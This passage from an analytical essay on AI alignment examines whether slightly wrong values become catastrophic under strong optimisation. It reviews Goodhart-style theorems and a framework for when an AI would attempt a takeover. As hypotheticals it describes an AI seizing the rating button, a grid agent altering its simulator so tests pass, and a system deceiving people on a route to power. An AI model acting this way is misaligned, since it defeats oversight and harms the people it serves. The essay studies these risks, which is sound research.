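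His evidence was that, in ordinary use, GPT-4 generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what he meant rather than what he literally said. He had not tested this systematically. He expected that developers would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use its answer. He also wrote, "I'm not arguing that GPT-4 actually cares about maximizing human value."

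Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent system to have trouble predicting human judgements. He said the difficulty was getting human values "into the AI's preferences", not "into the AI's predictive model", and that complexity matters because a complicated target is harder to get into the preferences than a simple one. In May 2024 he added a note to his 2007 essay, explaining that the story of the Outcome Pump was about "the algorithmic complexity of human values", not about what an AI system could understand. Soares recalled predicting in late 2021 or early 2022 that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions, so GPT-4's answers did not surprise him.

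Barnett answered that his critics were rebutting a claim he had not made. He agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand people. But he argued that a system that understands human values may lie about them or say nothing, whereas GPT-4 gives usable ratings of outcomes on request. In his view, if developers have a function that rates outcomes well, they only need to make a system care about that function, and that goal is much simpler to specify than everything people value.

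The older texts confirm both Barnett's claim that specification was part of the case and Yudkowsky's claim that the case did not depend on AI systems misunderstanding people. Barnett quotes a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote, "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things he cared about. But MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett also quotes, warned that it is not enough for a system to be "smart enough to figure out the intended goals", because developers must also make it pursue them.

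The more important question now is whether GPT-4's answers make it easier to give a system good goals. One reply to Barnett was that a programmer can also write a very short instruction to phone a random person and ask what is good, which nobody thinks solves much. Others answered that a stranger is slow and knows little about the decision, while a language model could be part of the system and judge every step using the same information the system has.

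Yudkowsky raised a more serious problem in a later exchange with Barnett. Any function that rates outcomes has to exist physically, for example as a person who presses a button. A powerful system that aims for high ratings might drug the person or seize the button. If the judge is a language model, the system might instead search for outcomes the model wrongly rates as excellent. Barnett thought developers could probably keep control of the judge, partly because checking a proposal is usually easier than coming up with it. GPT-4's sensible answers to everyday questions do not settle this, because nobody was searching for the worst outcome it would approve.

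There is also a reason to expect understanding to improve more reliably than motivation. A defender of MIRI's position argued that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad preferences. A system with mistaken ideas about chemistry will fail at chemistry, and its flawed reasoning will probably harm its other work too, but a system can be an excellent chemist without caring about people. A critic replied that training can penalise bad behaviour just as it penalises bad predictions. Developers can penalise behaviour they can see and score, but they cannot directly penalise a preference that has not yet affected what the system does.

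Barnett wanted the ratings to be about as good as an average person's. A commenter distinguished the values people report when asked from those they would reach after much more thought and discussion. GPT-4's answers are evidence mainly about the values people report, but avoiding disaster may not require knowing the others. Yudkowsky has written that present techniques would fail even at "please don't disassemble literally everyone with probability roughly 1". GPT-4 could easily tell that disassembling everyone is wrong, so if a system powerful enough to do it went ahead anyway, the reason would not be ignorance of human values.

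### One concept for human values

Wentworth later developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which, if true, could make good goals easier to instil. The hypothesis is that many different learners will summarise certain patterns in the world in the same way. For example, a gas has an enormous number of molecules, but predicting how it will push on a piston requires only a few quantities, such as its temperature and pressure. A human engineer and an AI system would both find those quantities useful, even if they wanted the piston for different purposes.

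If "human values" is a concept of this kind, a system that learns to predict people may come to represent it as a single thing. Training could then direct the system's motivation at the whole concept instead of having to instil each value separately. That would greatly reduce the danger in the boredom example, since the concept would already include boredom.

The experiments on emergent misalignment fit this idea. Language models seem to treat many kinds of good and bad behaviour as related, since training on one narrow subject changed behaviour on unrelated ones, for better as well as for worse. But these models may have picked up our concepts from the human writing they learned from. Better evidence would come from systems that developed similar concepts without learning from human descriptions.

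Adversarial examples are evidence on the other side. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes them as data specially prepared to look ordinary to people but very different to a machine learning model. A network may classify nearly every photograph of a bird as people would and still misclassify an altered picture that would fool nobody. So two learners can apply a concept the same way in ordinary cases but draw its boundaries in different places. Shah's reply about narrow data applies here too. If it is right, such errors should become rarer as systems learn from richer experience.

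Even if a system shares a human concept perfectly, that does not determine its goals. A network that has learned a lot about people also has concepts for what people say they value, what makes them press an approval button and what gets a high score in training. These may all be natural concepts, and in training they often recommend the same action. As with the red doors, training has to include cases where they recommend different actions, or favour one of them for some other reason.

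Greater understanding makes both the right concept and competing concepts easier to specify. In an invented example, specifying human values as a system's goal takes 60 bits of information and specifying a high score takes 50. After the system learns more about the world, the figures fall to 20 and 10. If each extra bit halves the chance that training finds a goal, the high score is about 1,000 times as likely as human values in both cases. Training on examples in which human values and the score conflict could change those odds, but a better understanding of human values alone would not.

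### Three kinds of error

A claim that an AI system has slightly wrong values is too vague to support premise 4. It is easier to judge a claim that a value is missing, misweighted, or right in familiar cases but wrong in unfamiliar ones.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the human value function $f$ and the system's value function $g$ each rate a state of the world $x$ by adding up several parts:

$$f(x)=\sum_i w_i\,v_i(x), \qquad g(x)=\sum_i w'_i\,v'_i(x)$$

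Here $v_i(x)$ measures how much of something people value, such as variety or friendship, the state $x$ contains, and the weight $w_i$ is how much it matters to them. Primed symbols are the system's versions. A value is missing if people give it a positive weight and the system gives it none ($w'_i = 0$). It is misweighted if both weights are positive but the system's is too large or too small compared with its other weights. In the remaining case, the system's measure $v'_i$ matches $v_i$ in situations like those in training but differs from it elsewhere.

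A researcher can look for a missing value by comparing situations that differ in that value and hardly anything else. If a system would give up any amount of variety for a tiny gain in pleasure, it probably gives variety no weight. The comparison has to separate the value from whatever usually accompanies it, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

Misweighting shows up in the trade-offs a system makes. GPT-4o's answers, for example, implied unequal values for American and Japanese lives. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* gives an older example: a 2021 version of GPT-3 summarised Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty. People value liberty, but the summary gave it a prominence it did not have in the original text. Mathematical results show that missing and misweighted values can cause very different amounts of harm under strong optimisation.

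Errors on unfamiliar cases are the hardest to find, because researchers have to think of the cases first and may not know the right answers. A system can learn from human judgements about promises between friends, but there are hardly any settled judgements about promises between copies of the same mind. One commenter on Grace's post worried less that human values are complex than that people do not know them. If people do not know what they value in a new situation, they cannot supply correct training examples or easily tell afterwards whether the system got it wrong.

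The kind of error that matters also depends on what developers want the system to do. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that developers should aim for systems that follow instructions safely, because this goal tolerates much more error than letting a system's own values determine the future. Such a system most needs a strong motive to reject rogue actions, such as escaping human control, regardless of the results it expects from them. It could have poor taste in music and odd views about liberty and still be safe. But the motive could be missing, too weak to override the wish to finish a task, or reliable only in situations that resemble the system's training.

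## What the theorems say about optimising slightly wrong values

The harm from a missing, misweighted or unreliable value depends on how hard the system optimises and which states of the world it can reach. Researchers have tried to work out this harm mathematically by comparing the human value function $f$ with the system's value function $g$. Most of their results are versions of Goodhart's law, the principle that a proxy tends to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimises it hard.

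### When small errors stay small

Some errors do little harm however powerful the system is. Suppose $g(x)$ is never more than $e$ away from $f(x)$, whatever the state $x$. Let $x_f$ be the best state by human values and $x_g$ the state the system likes best. Then

$$f(x_g)\ \ge\ g(x_g)-e\ \ge\ g(x_f)-e\ \ge\ f(x_f)-2e$$

The first and last steps hold because the two functions never differ by more than $e$. The middle step holds because no state has a higher $g$ than $x_g$. So a system that perfectly optimises $g$ loses at most $2e$. If $f$ runs from 0 for the worst possible world to 1 for the best, and $e$ is 0.05, the world the system chooses is at most 0.1 worse than the best one.

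Strong optimisation therefore makes premise 4 true only if the system's values are badly wrong about at least one state it can reach. A value function can be almost exactly right about nearly every state and still have such an error, as when a mind without boredom gives its highest rating to endless repetition. Strong optimisation is likely to find any state that $g$ greatly overrates, as in the search for the most face-like image.

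Whether an error in a system's values is small depends on what the system can achieve. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies systems that learn values by watching people choose. A person who picks vegetables over ice cream may prefer the taste or may want to be healthy, and a system that can't tell which may come to value a means as an end.

In their example, an agent waits for a chance to prepare for a task, loses 1 point by preparing, earns a large prize, and goes back to waiting. Suppose the prize is 20 points and the wait lasts 15 steps on average. A full cycle then takes about 17 steps and earns 19 points, or 1.1 per step. Now suppose the agent values each step of preparing at 1.3 points instead of −1. By its own values, preparing for ever earns 1.3 points per step, while the full cycle earns only about 1.25. So it never collects the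 prize, and people lose 1 point at every step, the worst possible result.

Every policy averages between −1 and 1.1 points per step, so the error of 2.3 points is larger than the whole range of what the agent can achieve, even though it looks small next to a prize of 20. The $2e$ bound allows a loss of up to 4.6 points per step, so it doesn't rule out any policy.

### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a robot with a proxy that leaves out at least one of the things people value. They describe each state of the world by a list of attributes and assume that people always want more of each. The proxy also goes up with every attribute it includes. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

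They prove that if the robot settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could give up a little of it and use the resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the robot would not have settled yet.

Their example is a website that recommends posts. Its designers value the sum of advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of posts and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100, so the highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. Suppose the site starts with 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16. The designers then tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than well-being. If none of the four can go below zero, the site ends up with about 7.1 of each and nothing of the other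 two, for a total of 14.1, which is less than it started with.

This loss is hardly a catastrophe, since the site still achieves 71% of the best possible total. With this resource limit, a proxy that includes $J$ out of $L$ attributes achieves $\sqrt{J/L}$ of that total, so leaving out one value in a hundred would reduce it by about half a per cent. But if the site's worth were the product of the four numbers instead of their sum, it would be zero.

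Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a more alarming theorem. It applies when, for every level of human value, the set of states that are at least that good and within the resource limit is compact. This means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit within the set, and that the set includes its own boundary. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push human value down to any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

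The philosopher Sven Neth criticises this condition in detail in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). The paper gives an example with two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. Human value is $x+y$, neither attribute can go below zero, and the resource limit is $2^x+2^y \le 20$. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A robot that maximises happiness alone ends up with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. The world is then worse off if it started with 3 of each (a total of 6), but slightly better off if it started with 2 of each (a total of 4). The example satisfies compactness, yet the robot can leave people better off because beauty cannot fall below zero. The theorem predicts a disaster only if the neglected attribute can fall much further than it can here.

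In another way, compactness is too demanding, because it excludes every value function with a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces $x+y$ with a function that squeezes the same total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x+y)}}$$

The condition now fails, but the robot still ends up in the corner with no beauty. On this scale, though, the corner is worth 0.986 and the best state 0.999, so the loss is tiny. To say how bad a final state is, one needs to know both which attributes have gone and how much people would mind.

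Leaving out a value can even be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, human value is $x+2y$, the resource limit is $x+y\le 5$, and the proxy is $y$ alone. The robot puts all its resources into $y$, as people would have chosen to do, because a unit of $y$ is worth twice as much to them as a unit of $x$. An incomplete proxy misses the best outcome only if every best outcome includes some of what the proxy leaves out.

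Neth points out two further limits. The theorem describes where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there, so the harm might take a very long time to appear. Many proxies also have flaws other than omission. A proxy may include every attribute but give them the wrong weights, or it may measure something that people don't value but that usually accompanies what they do value.

### Errors with heavy tails

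Suppose a system rates many plans, and each rating is the plan's true value plus a random error. Picking the highest-rated plan favours good plans, but also plans that the system overrates. Whether the chosen plan is any good depends on whether extremely good plans are more common than extreme errors.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors, both independent of true value. Very large light-tailed errors are extremely rare, as with a bell curve. If errors are light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, choosing plans with higher and higher ratings leads to higher and higher true value. Heavy-tailed errors become rare much more slowly as their size increases. If they are also sufficiently heavier-tailed than true value, the average true value of the chosen plans falls back to the average of all plans as the required rating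 rises.

Suppose true value follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If errors follow the same curve, plans rated above 10 have an average true value of about 5, and plans rated above 100 average about 50. Suppose instead that the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$. One plan in 100 then has an error above 10, but fewer than one in $10^{22}$ has a true value above 10. Nearly every plan rated above 10 has that rating because of a large error, and the average true value of these plans is only about 0.2. For plans rated above 100, it is about 0.02.

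Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the chosen plans are no worse on average than plans picked at random. The name better fits cases where the largest errors occur on the worst plans. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes such a case, where selecting for high ratings drives true value down without limit. This can happen even if the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value.

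El-Mhamdi and Hoang also consider how selective someone can be before the ratings stop helping to tell the remaining plans apart. Suppose ratings have a correlation of 0.99 with true value, where 1 is perfect. With heavy-tailed errors, their rough rule is not to be more selective than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. With bell-curve errors, their formula implies that a correlation of 0.99 is enough to select about the best one in 50 billion. So the correlation alone is little guide to how strongly a proxy can be optimised before it stops being useful.

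This matters for chatbots, because developers often train a second model to predict human ratings, use its scores as the reward, and penalise the chatbot for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty does not guarantee good results if scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose a chatbot behaves as before, except that one time in a million it gives an answer that the second model overrates by 100 million points. Its average score rises by 100, but its behaviour has hardly changed, so the penalty can be very small if such answers were not too unlikely to begin with.

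Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available scoring models, using tens of thousands of pieces of text. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. When they searched for text that would score unusually high, they found only modestly high scores, on text that an ordinary chatbot would almost never write. These results give some reassurance about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues expect that real errors are not independent of true value, and they warn that future scoring models may have heavier tails. Developers can remove the tails by capping the score, although a capped score can still rank the wrong answers highest.

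### One wrong number on a railway

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines optimisation in a way that covers many kinds of system. An optimiser starts with a probability distribution $p$ that gives every state of the world some chance, then shifts probability between states depending on $g$ and its optimisation power $k$. If $k$ is zero, nothing changes. As $k$ increases, the expected value of $g$ never falls. As $k$ grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states where $g$ is as close as you like to its maximum, and the expected value of $g$ approaches that maximum.

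They call $g$ catastrophic if this process pushes the expected value of $f$ down to its minimum, whichever optimiser is used and wherever it starts. This strict definition excludes many value functions that could be very harmful with some optimisers but not with others.

One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which gives each state $x$ the probability

$$\Omega_k(g,p)(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}$$

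Cross and colleagues imagine a system that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People most want both trains to go straight. It is slightly worse if only one turns, and if both turn, they crash. The system's values match people's in three of the four possible outcomes, but it gives the crash the highest possible rating.

| Outcome | Human value $f$ | System's value $g$ |
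|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose all four outcomes start with a probability of 1/4. At $k=10$, the formula weights them by $e^9$, $e^7$, $e^4$ and $e^{10}$, or about 8,103, 1,097, 55 and 22,026. The crash has about 70% of the total weight, so the expected human value is only 0.26. The results for other levels of optimisation power are:

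| Optimisation power $k$ | Chance of a crash | Expected $f$ if the system optimises $g$ | Expected $f$ if it optimises $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.006 | 0.90 |

The wrong value makes little difference at $k=1$ but destroys almost everything at $k=50$. The example is consistent with the $2e$ bound because the system's rating of the crash is off by 1, which is the full length of the scale.

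The result depends heavily on the crash's initial probability. Suppose this is one in a million, and the other three outcomes share the rest equally. Expected human value starts at about 0.67 and reaches 0.90 at $k=50$, so the system seems to work almost perfectly. But at $k=200$ it is about 0.0006. The crash becomes more likely than both trains going straight once $k$ passes about 127, and making the crash ten times rarer at the start would raise this threshold by only 23. A rare flaw can therefore go unnoticed in a weak system but eventually dominate the behaviour of a strong one.

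Cross and colleagues work out how much error a test must allow before a catastrophic $g$ can pass. If there are finitely many states and people regard none of them as perfect, a single misjudged state is enough. If some states are perfect, and people's values have at least three levels, $g$ must misjudge every perfect state and at least one other. With 1,000 states, 99 of them perfect, it would have to misjudge at least 100. People are therefore safer if they regard many states as perfect.

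In a world that varies continuously, even a very strict test can pass a catastrophic $g$. Suppose developers require $g$ to be within a small tolerance of $f$ in all but a tiny fraction of cases. Cross and colleagues take a state that people rate 0 and give $g$ a thin spike there that rises to 1. They also change $g$ slightly elsewhere so that no other state rates as high. They can always make the spike thin enough to meet the requirement. If it covers a billionth of the cases, a test on a million random cases has a 99.9% chance of missing it, but a powerful enough optimiser will still end up at its peak.

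They acknowledge that they have shown only that catastrophic value functions exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They describe the spike as "not particularly natural", and expect most natural value functions that pass a strong test to suit people well. To estimate the probability of catastrophe, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible $g$, which depends on training's inductive bias. They point out that even if we assume training favours simple functions, the probability of any particular function could be almost anything, depending on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

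The altered pictures that fool image classifiers show that trained networks can be badly wrong on inputs that ordinary testing misses. They don't show that a system's values would have similar flaws, or that the most overrated states would be terrible. Even so, the spike is worth taking seriously as a practical possibility.

### Getting the trade-offs wrong

Cross and colleagues also study misweighted value functions, which increase with all the same attributes as $f$ but trade them off differently. A system that optimises such a function ends up at, or arbitrarily close to, a state where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. There may be many such states, though, and each of them, including the one people like least, can result from optimising some function of this kind.

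Their example is a system that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and values both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. With some weightings of the two, it will buy the cheapest ingredients, serve as many meals as it can, and give up customer satisfaction entirely.

They also mention a simple case with two attributes, $a$ and $b$, where $f=2a+b$ and $g=a+2b$. If neither attribute can be negative, we can calculate the loss from this error under different limits on what is feasible.

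| What is feasible | What the system chooses | Human value of its choice | Best possible human value | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ can both reach 1 | $a=1,\ b=1$ | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| $a^2+b^2\le 1$ | $a\approx 0.45,\ b\approx 0.89$ | 1.79 | 2.24 | 80% |
| $a+b\le 1$ | $a=0,\ b=1$ | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| $a+b/0.51\le 1$ | $a=0,\ b=0.51$ | 0.51 | 2 | 26% |

The two value functions are the same in every row, so the outcomes differ only because the feasible options do. If the attributes don't compete, the wrong weights do no harm. With the curved limit in the second row, each attribute gets harder to increase as it grows, so the system chooses a mixture. With a straight limit, it goes to one extreme. In the last row, giving up one unit of $a$ adds only 0.51 units of $b$, which people would consider a terrible exchange but which is a slight gain by the system's values.

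No limit on what is feasible could make these particular weights cost more than three-quarters of the possible value. Since $a$ and $b$ are never negative, $f$ is never more than twice $g$, and $g$ is never more than twice $f$. Therefore

$$f(x_g)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,g(x_g)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,g(x_f)\ \ge\ \tfrac14\,f(x_f)$$

If total value is a weighted sum of attributes that can't be negative, a system whose weights are each wrong by at most a factor of $c$ achieves at least $1/c^2$ of the best possible value. With weights wrong by at most 10%, it would achieve over 80%. The guarantee doesn't cover a missing value, because a weight of zero is not within any factor of a positive one.

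The guarantee also fails if values are not additive. If human value is $a\times b$ and the system still optimises $a+2b$ under the limit $a+b\le 1$, it chooses $a=0$ and the result is worth nothing. So modest errors in weighting support premise 4 only if people's values combine in this way. Otherwise, the system might waste half of the future's potential value and still make the future much better than the present.

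### How much information a safe goal needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to show that catastrophe is more than a possibility. They treat people's true values as random from the system's point of view, and ask how much information about those values developers would have to give it. They consider objectives that score outcomes rather than actions, and an agent with enough information about its environment to find the policy with the highest expected score.

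In one of their examples, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its developers reward it for having few power cuts and for passing regular simulation tests. Most cuts happen because safety systems shut down part of the grid when a sensor reading gets too high. The agent raises the limits on these readings to reduce cuts, then alters the simulator so that its software still passes. A huge blackout becomes much more likely. Developers could forbid any trick they thought of, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are far too many to list in advance.

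They compare the agent with two baselines. The first is the value people get from an agent that knows nothing, which is roughly the present situation in their view. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but does little harm. The second is the value people get from a very capable agent that optimises an objective unrelated to what they care about. This is close to zero if most ways of rearranging the world are worthless. They call performance catastrophic if it is below some threshold $V$ between the two baselines.

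Their theorem gives the least information about people's values, in bits, that an objective must contain for the agent to reach the threshold:

$$I\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{b}+(1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-b}\right]$$

Here the baseline $b$ is the average value of optimising an unrelated objective, plus half the standard deviation of that value. The attainability $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, for the outcome where this chance is highest. The bracketed part is related to the information needed to identify one safe outcome. Dividing by $p$ makes the total larger because many safe outcomes will turn out to be impossible, so developers need to identify a lot of them.

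Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline term is 0.01 and attainability is one in a million. The part in brackets is about 2.33, so the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits. That is about 290 kilobytes, or roughly the plain text of a 50,000-word book. Yudkowsky estimated that the part of the human genome that wires the brain contains about 25 times as much. An objective of 2.3 million bits is not prohibitively large, so the pessimistic conclusion holds only if $p$ or $b$ is much smaller.

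| Baseline term $b$ | Attainability $p$ | Least information needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10^{-6}$ | 290 kilobytes |
| $10^{-100}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 21 megabytes |
| 0.01 | $10^{-12}$ | 290 gigabytes |
| 0.01 | $10^{-18}$ | 290,000 terabytes |

Reducing $b$ makes little difference because the formula depends on its logarithm, but reducing $p$ matters far more. Developers who train systems on vast amounts of human writing might be able to obtain even 290 gigabytes, though only some of that writing would be informative about human values.

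Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind. In the grid example, an outcome is a record of everything the agent will observe in future, and they suggest that specifying one could take terabytes. They think developers might need millions or billions of them. For the part in brackets to reach even one terabyte (8 trillion bits), $b$ would have to be about $2^{-16{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. It could conceivably be that small if the possible outcomes include every string of data, since nearly all of those are meaningless noise. But the agent can bring about only records that a real grid could produce, and developers don't need to tell it to avoid the rest.

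The theorem excludes this reply by assuming that people's values are independent of what is attainable. It also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so knowing that people want a working grid on a wet Tuesday would not help predict whether they want one on a dry Tuesday. With values like that, nobody could do better than list good outcomes one at a time. Real values have patterns, and a system that learns from examples relies on them.

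Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation, so they prove a second version in which outcomes come in groups. All the outcomes in a group have the same value, but knowing one group's value still doesn't help predict another's. Attainability is now the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group. They argue that this chance could still be tiny, for example if the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable.

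Wet and dry Tuesdays are a counterexample. The agent cannot choose the weather, so at most one of the two is attainable, but people value a working grid about equally on both. A group that included a working grid in every kind of weather would be attainable whatever the weather. If a capable agent could reach some outcome in such a group half the time, the bound would be under 5 bits. The theorem therefore supports the pessimistic conclusion only if good outcomes have very little in common that a system could learn. A bound under 5 bits would not show that 5 bits are enough to make an objective safe, since the theorem gives only a minimum.

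The agent in the theorem also explicitly optimises a fixed objective. As Marklund and colleagues note, a system released with fixed weights may not do this, so the result applies to such a system only if it behaves as though it did.

Their last theorem, "Goldilocks' Law", is about agents with limited capability. However little information developers can provide, there is an objective containing no more than that amount and a level of optimisation pressure at which an agent pursuing it does better than an agent that knows nothing. The only condition is that the best policies available to an ignorant agent sometimes differ in how well they turn out. The theorem doesn't give the right level of pressure or the size of the improvement, which could be very small.

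In the railway example with the one-in-a-million crash, optimising the faulty values can bring a large improvement, but it might be hard to know when to stop. Optimising them beats leaving the switches to chance as long as $k$ is below about 117. To calculate that limit, someone would have to know how likely a crash was at the start and how much the system overrates a crash, and anyone who knew how much it overrates a crash could correct its values.

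## Limits on optimisation, shared power and correction

The harm a wrong value does depends partly on how much the rest of the world constrains the system. Alex Turner, who helped to develop shard theory, therefore treats value fragility as a measure of how much worse the outcome gets, by human standards, when the values that steer events change slightly, given how everything else responds. Whether value is fragile depends on which change is made and what happens next. Faulty values that could be ruinous in an unrestrained maximiser might do little harm in a system that optimises mildly.

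In discussion with Turner, John Wentworth sketched a toy model of this. Near the best state of the world, human value falls roughly as

$$f(x)\ \approx\ f(x_f)-\tfrac12\sum_i \lambda_i d_i^2$$

where $d_i$ is how far the system has pushed the world in direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is how much people mind. Suppose $\lambda$ is 2 in one direction and 0.02 in another. A push of one unit costs 1 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. If laws, rivals or physical limits prevent movement in the first direction, the system's errors cost little, although its values are as wrong as before. The formula works only near the best state, so it doesn't describe the system in premise 5, which nothing checks and which can move the world a long way.

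### How extreme the optimisation has to be

In 2024 Joe Carlsmith distinguished fragility from the claim that two slightly different minds would reach different values after thinking for a long time. Fragility concerns only how much any remaining difference would matter. Either claim could be true without the other. Many sorts of mind might converge on the same values even if any other values would be disastrous, or they might end up with slightly different values and still build worlds that the others would like.

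If small differences in values survive reflection and are also ruinous, people have reason to fear each other. In an essay on this problem, Carlsmith points out that the usual argument for fragility, a version of Goodhart's law, isn't specific to AI. Some of his friends would accept endless repetition of a blissful experience, which is one of Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future. So the argument implies that an all-powerful friend might ruin the world about as thoroughly as an AI could. Carlsmith thinks many people would do much better than that. If he is right, something less than exact agreement on values can protect the outcome, such as caring how things go by other people's standards. An AI system might have that too.

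A system that wants only paperclips has a large error in its values, and it needs hardly any optimisation power to disappoint people, since even a modest paperclip factory contains little that they value. Carlsmith considers a smaller error, in a system that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. Suppose it counts something as a harm only if somebody complains. When it helps with homework, this makes almost no difference. If it ran a country, it might conclude that the surest way to prevent harm was to stop people complaining. Carlsmith thinks some degree of extreme optimisation is needed before such a system behaves very differently from one with the right concepts, but he regards the amount needed as an open question.

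### Many systems instead of one

People often worry less about fragility if many agents share power. Carlsmith tests this view by supposing that none of the agents has exactly your values and that you have no power yourself. He finds no strong reason why the result would be better for you than rule by one such agent.

If the agents divide the universe between them, one may fill its share with paperclips and another with staples. If they bargain, they may compromise and then act like one agent with merged values. Rivalry might stop each of them from getting more than 90% of what it wants, but Carlsmith can't think of a convincing case where this leaves more of what you want. He takes seriously the idea that agents that have to deal with each other create something healthier than any of them would alone, as in an ecosystem, but says someone needs to explain how.

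Sharing power among several AI systems could help if their values have different errors. Suppose people value ten things, and each of ten systems lacks a different one. If the systems bargain over one common world, nine of them will still favour each value. If they split the world into ten parts, with one system running each, every part will lack one value, and will be worth nothing if total value is found by multiplying the ten values together. If all ten systems lack the same value, bargaining won't restore it. Such a shared gap is quite likely, because developers use similar data and methods.

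If people keep some of the power, they can use it for what they value. Whether they keep it depends on whether the AI systems would rather take it.

### When a system would try to take over

Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) sets out what a rational attempt would require. The system must be able to make plans and carry them out, and takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about outcomes in the world, far enough ahead for a takeover to pay off. Its decision then depends on five factors:

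- Non-takeover satisfaction ($B$): how much it values its best option that doesn't involve seizing power.
- Ambition ($A$): how much it values the world it expects after a successful takeover.
- Inhibition ($I$): how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way.
- Success probability ($p$): how likely it thinks it is to succeed.
- Failed-takeover aversion: how much it dislikes the result of trying and failing, which has the value $F$.

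On a simple expected-value calculation, it makes the attempt if

$$p\,(A-I)+(1-p)\,F\ >\ B$$

Suppose success is worth 100 to the system, failure is worth 0, and it has no inhibitions.

| Chance of success | Value to the system of a future run by people | Expected value of an attempt | Does it try? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99 | 99.9 | Yes |
| 99.9% | 1 | 99.9 | Yes |
| 30% | 99 | 30 | No |
| 30% | 1 | 30 | Yes |

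Where takeover is very easy, the system tries it even if a future run by people would give it 99% of what it wants. Value fragility hardly affects that decision, but it determines whether people would like what the system then does with the world. Even a system with excellent values might take control if doing so were easy and violated none of its principles. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky describes two approaches to alignment, one of which is to build a system that wants exactly what people would want on reflection and can safely run everything without accepting their input.

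Where takeover is hard, value fragility can determine whether an AI attempts it, because small differences in values can matter as much to the AI as to people. People with superintelligent help might optimise the future strongly for human values, and a system with slightly different values could find that future nearly worthless. It would then have little to lose by attempting a takeover, even with a low chance of success.

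The system would also not try if it valued failure at −50, because the attempt in the last row would then be worth −5. Nor would it try if it trusted people to leave it something worth 40. Carlsmith suggests that people could commit to this if they found a way to make the commitment credible. In a comment to Carlsmith on the framework, Matthew Barnett said that the drawbacks of seizing power unlawfully or destructively were central to why he worries less than most.

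Inhibitions are less reliable where takeover is easy. A system averse to lying may have so many routes to power that one of them involves deceiving people without doing anything it counts as lying. But an aversion to ruling over people at all would apply to every route, because any successful takeover involves ruling over them.

### Whether a wrong goal would lead that far

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that defenders of the case for catastrophe often move between claims of very different strength. Power would help agents achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that they will pursue it, and still less that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

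A system that slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea is misaligned, but this error gives no reason to expect it to take power from people. Thorstad says the argument for expecting that outcome requires a system that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or enough weight to another goal to outweigh that harm. He thinks existing examples of goal misgeneralisation fall well short of this, and that many of them depend on very simple systems, such as the agent that hoarded keys. He expects broader training to reduce these errors.

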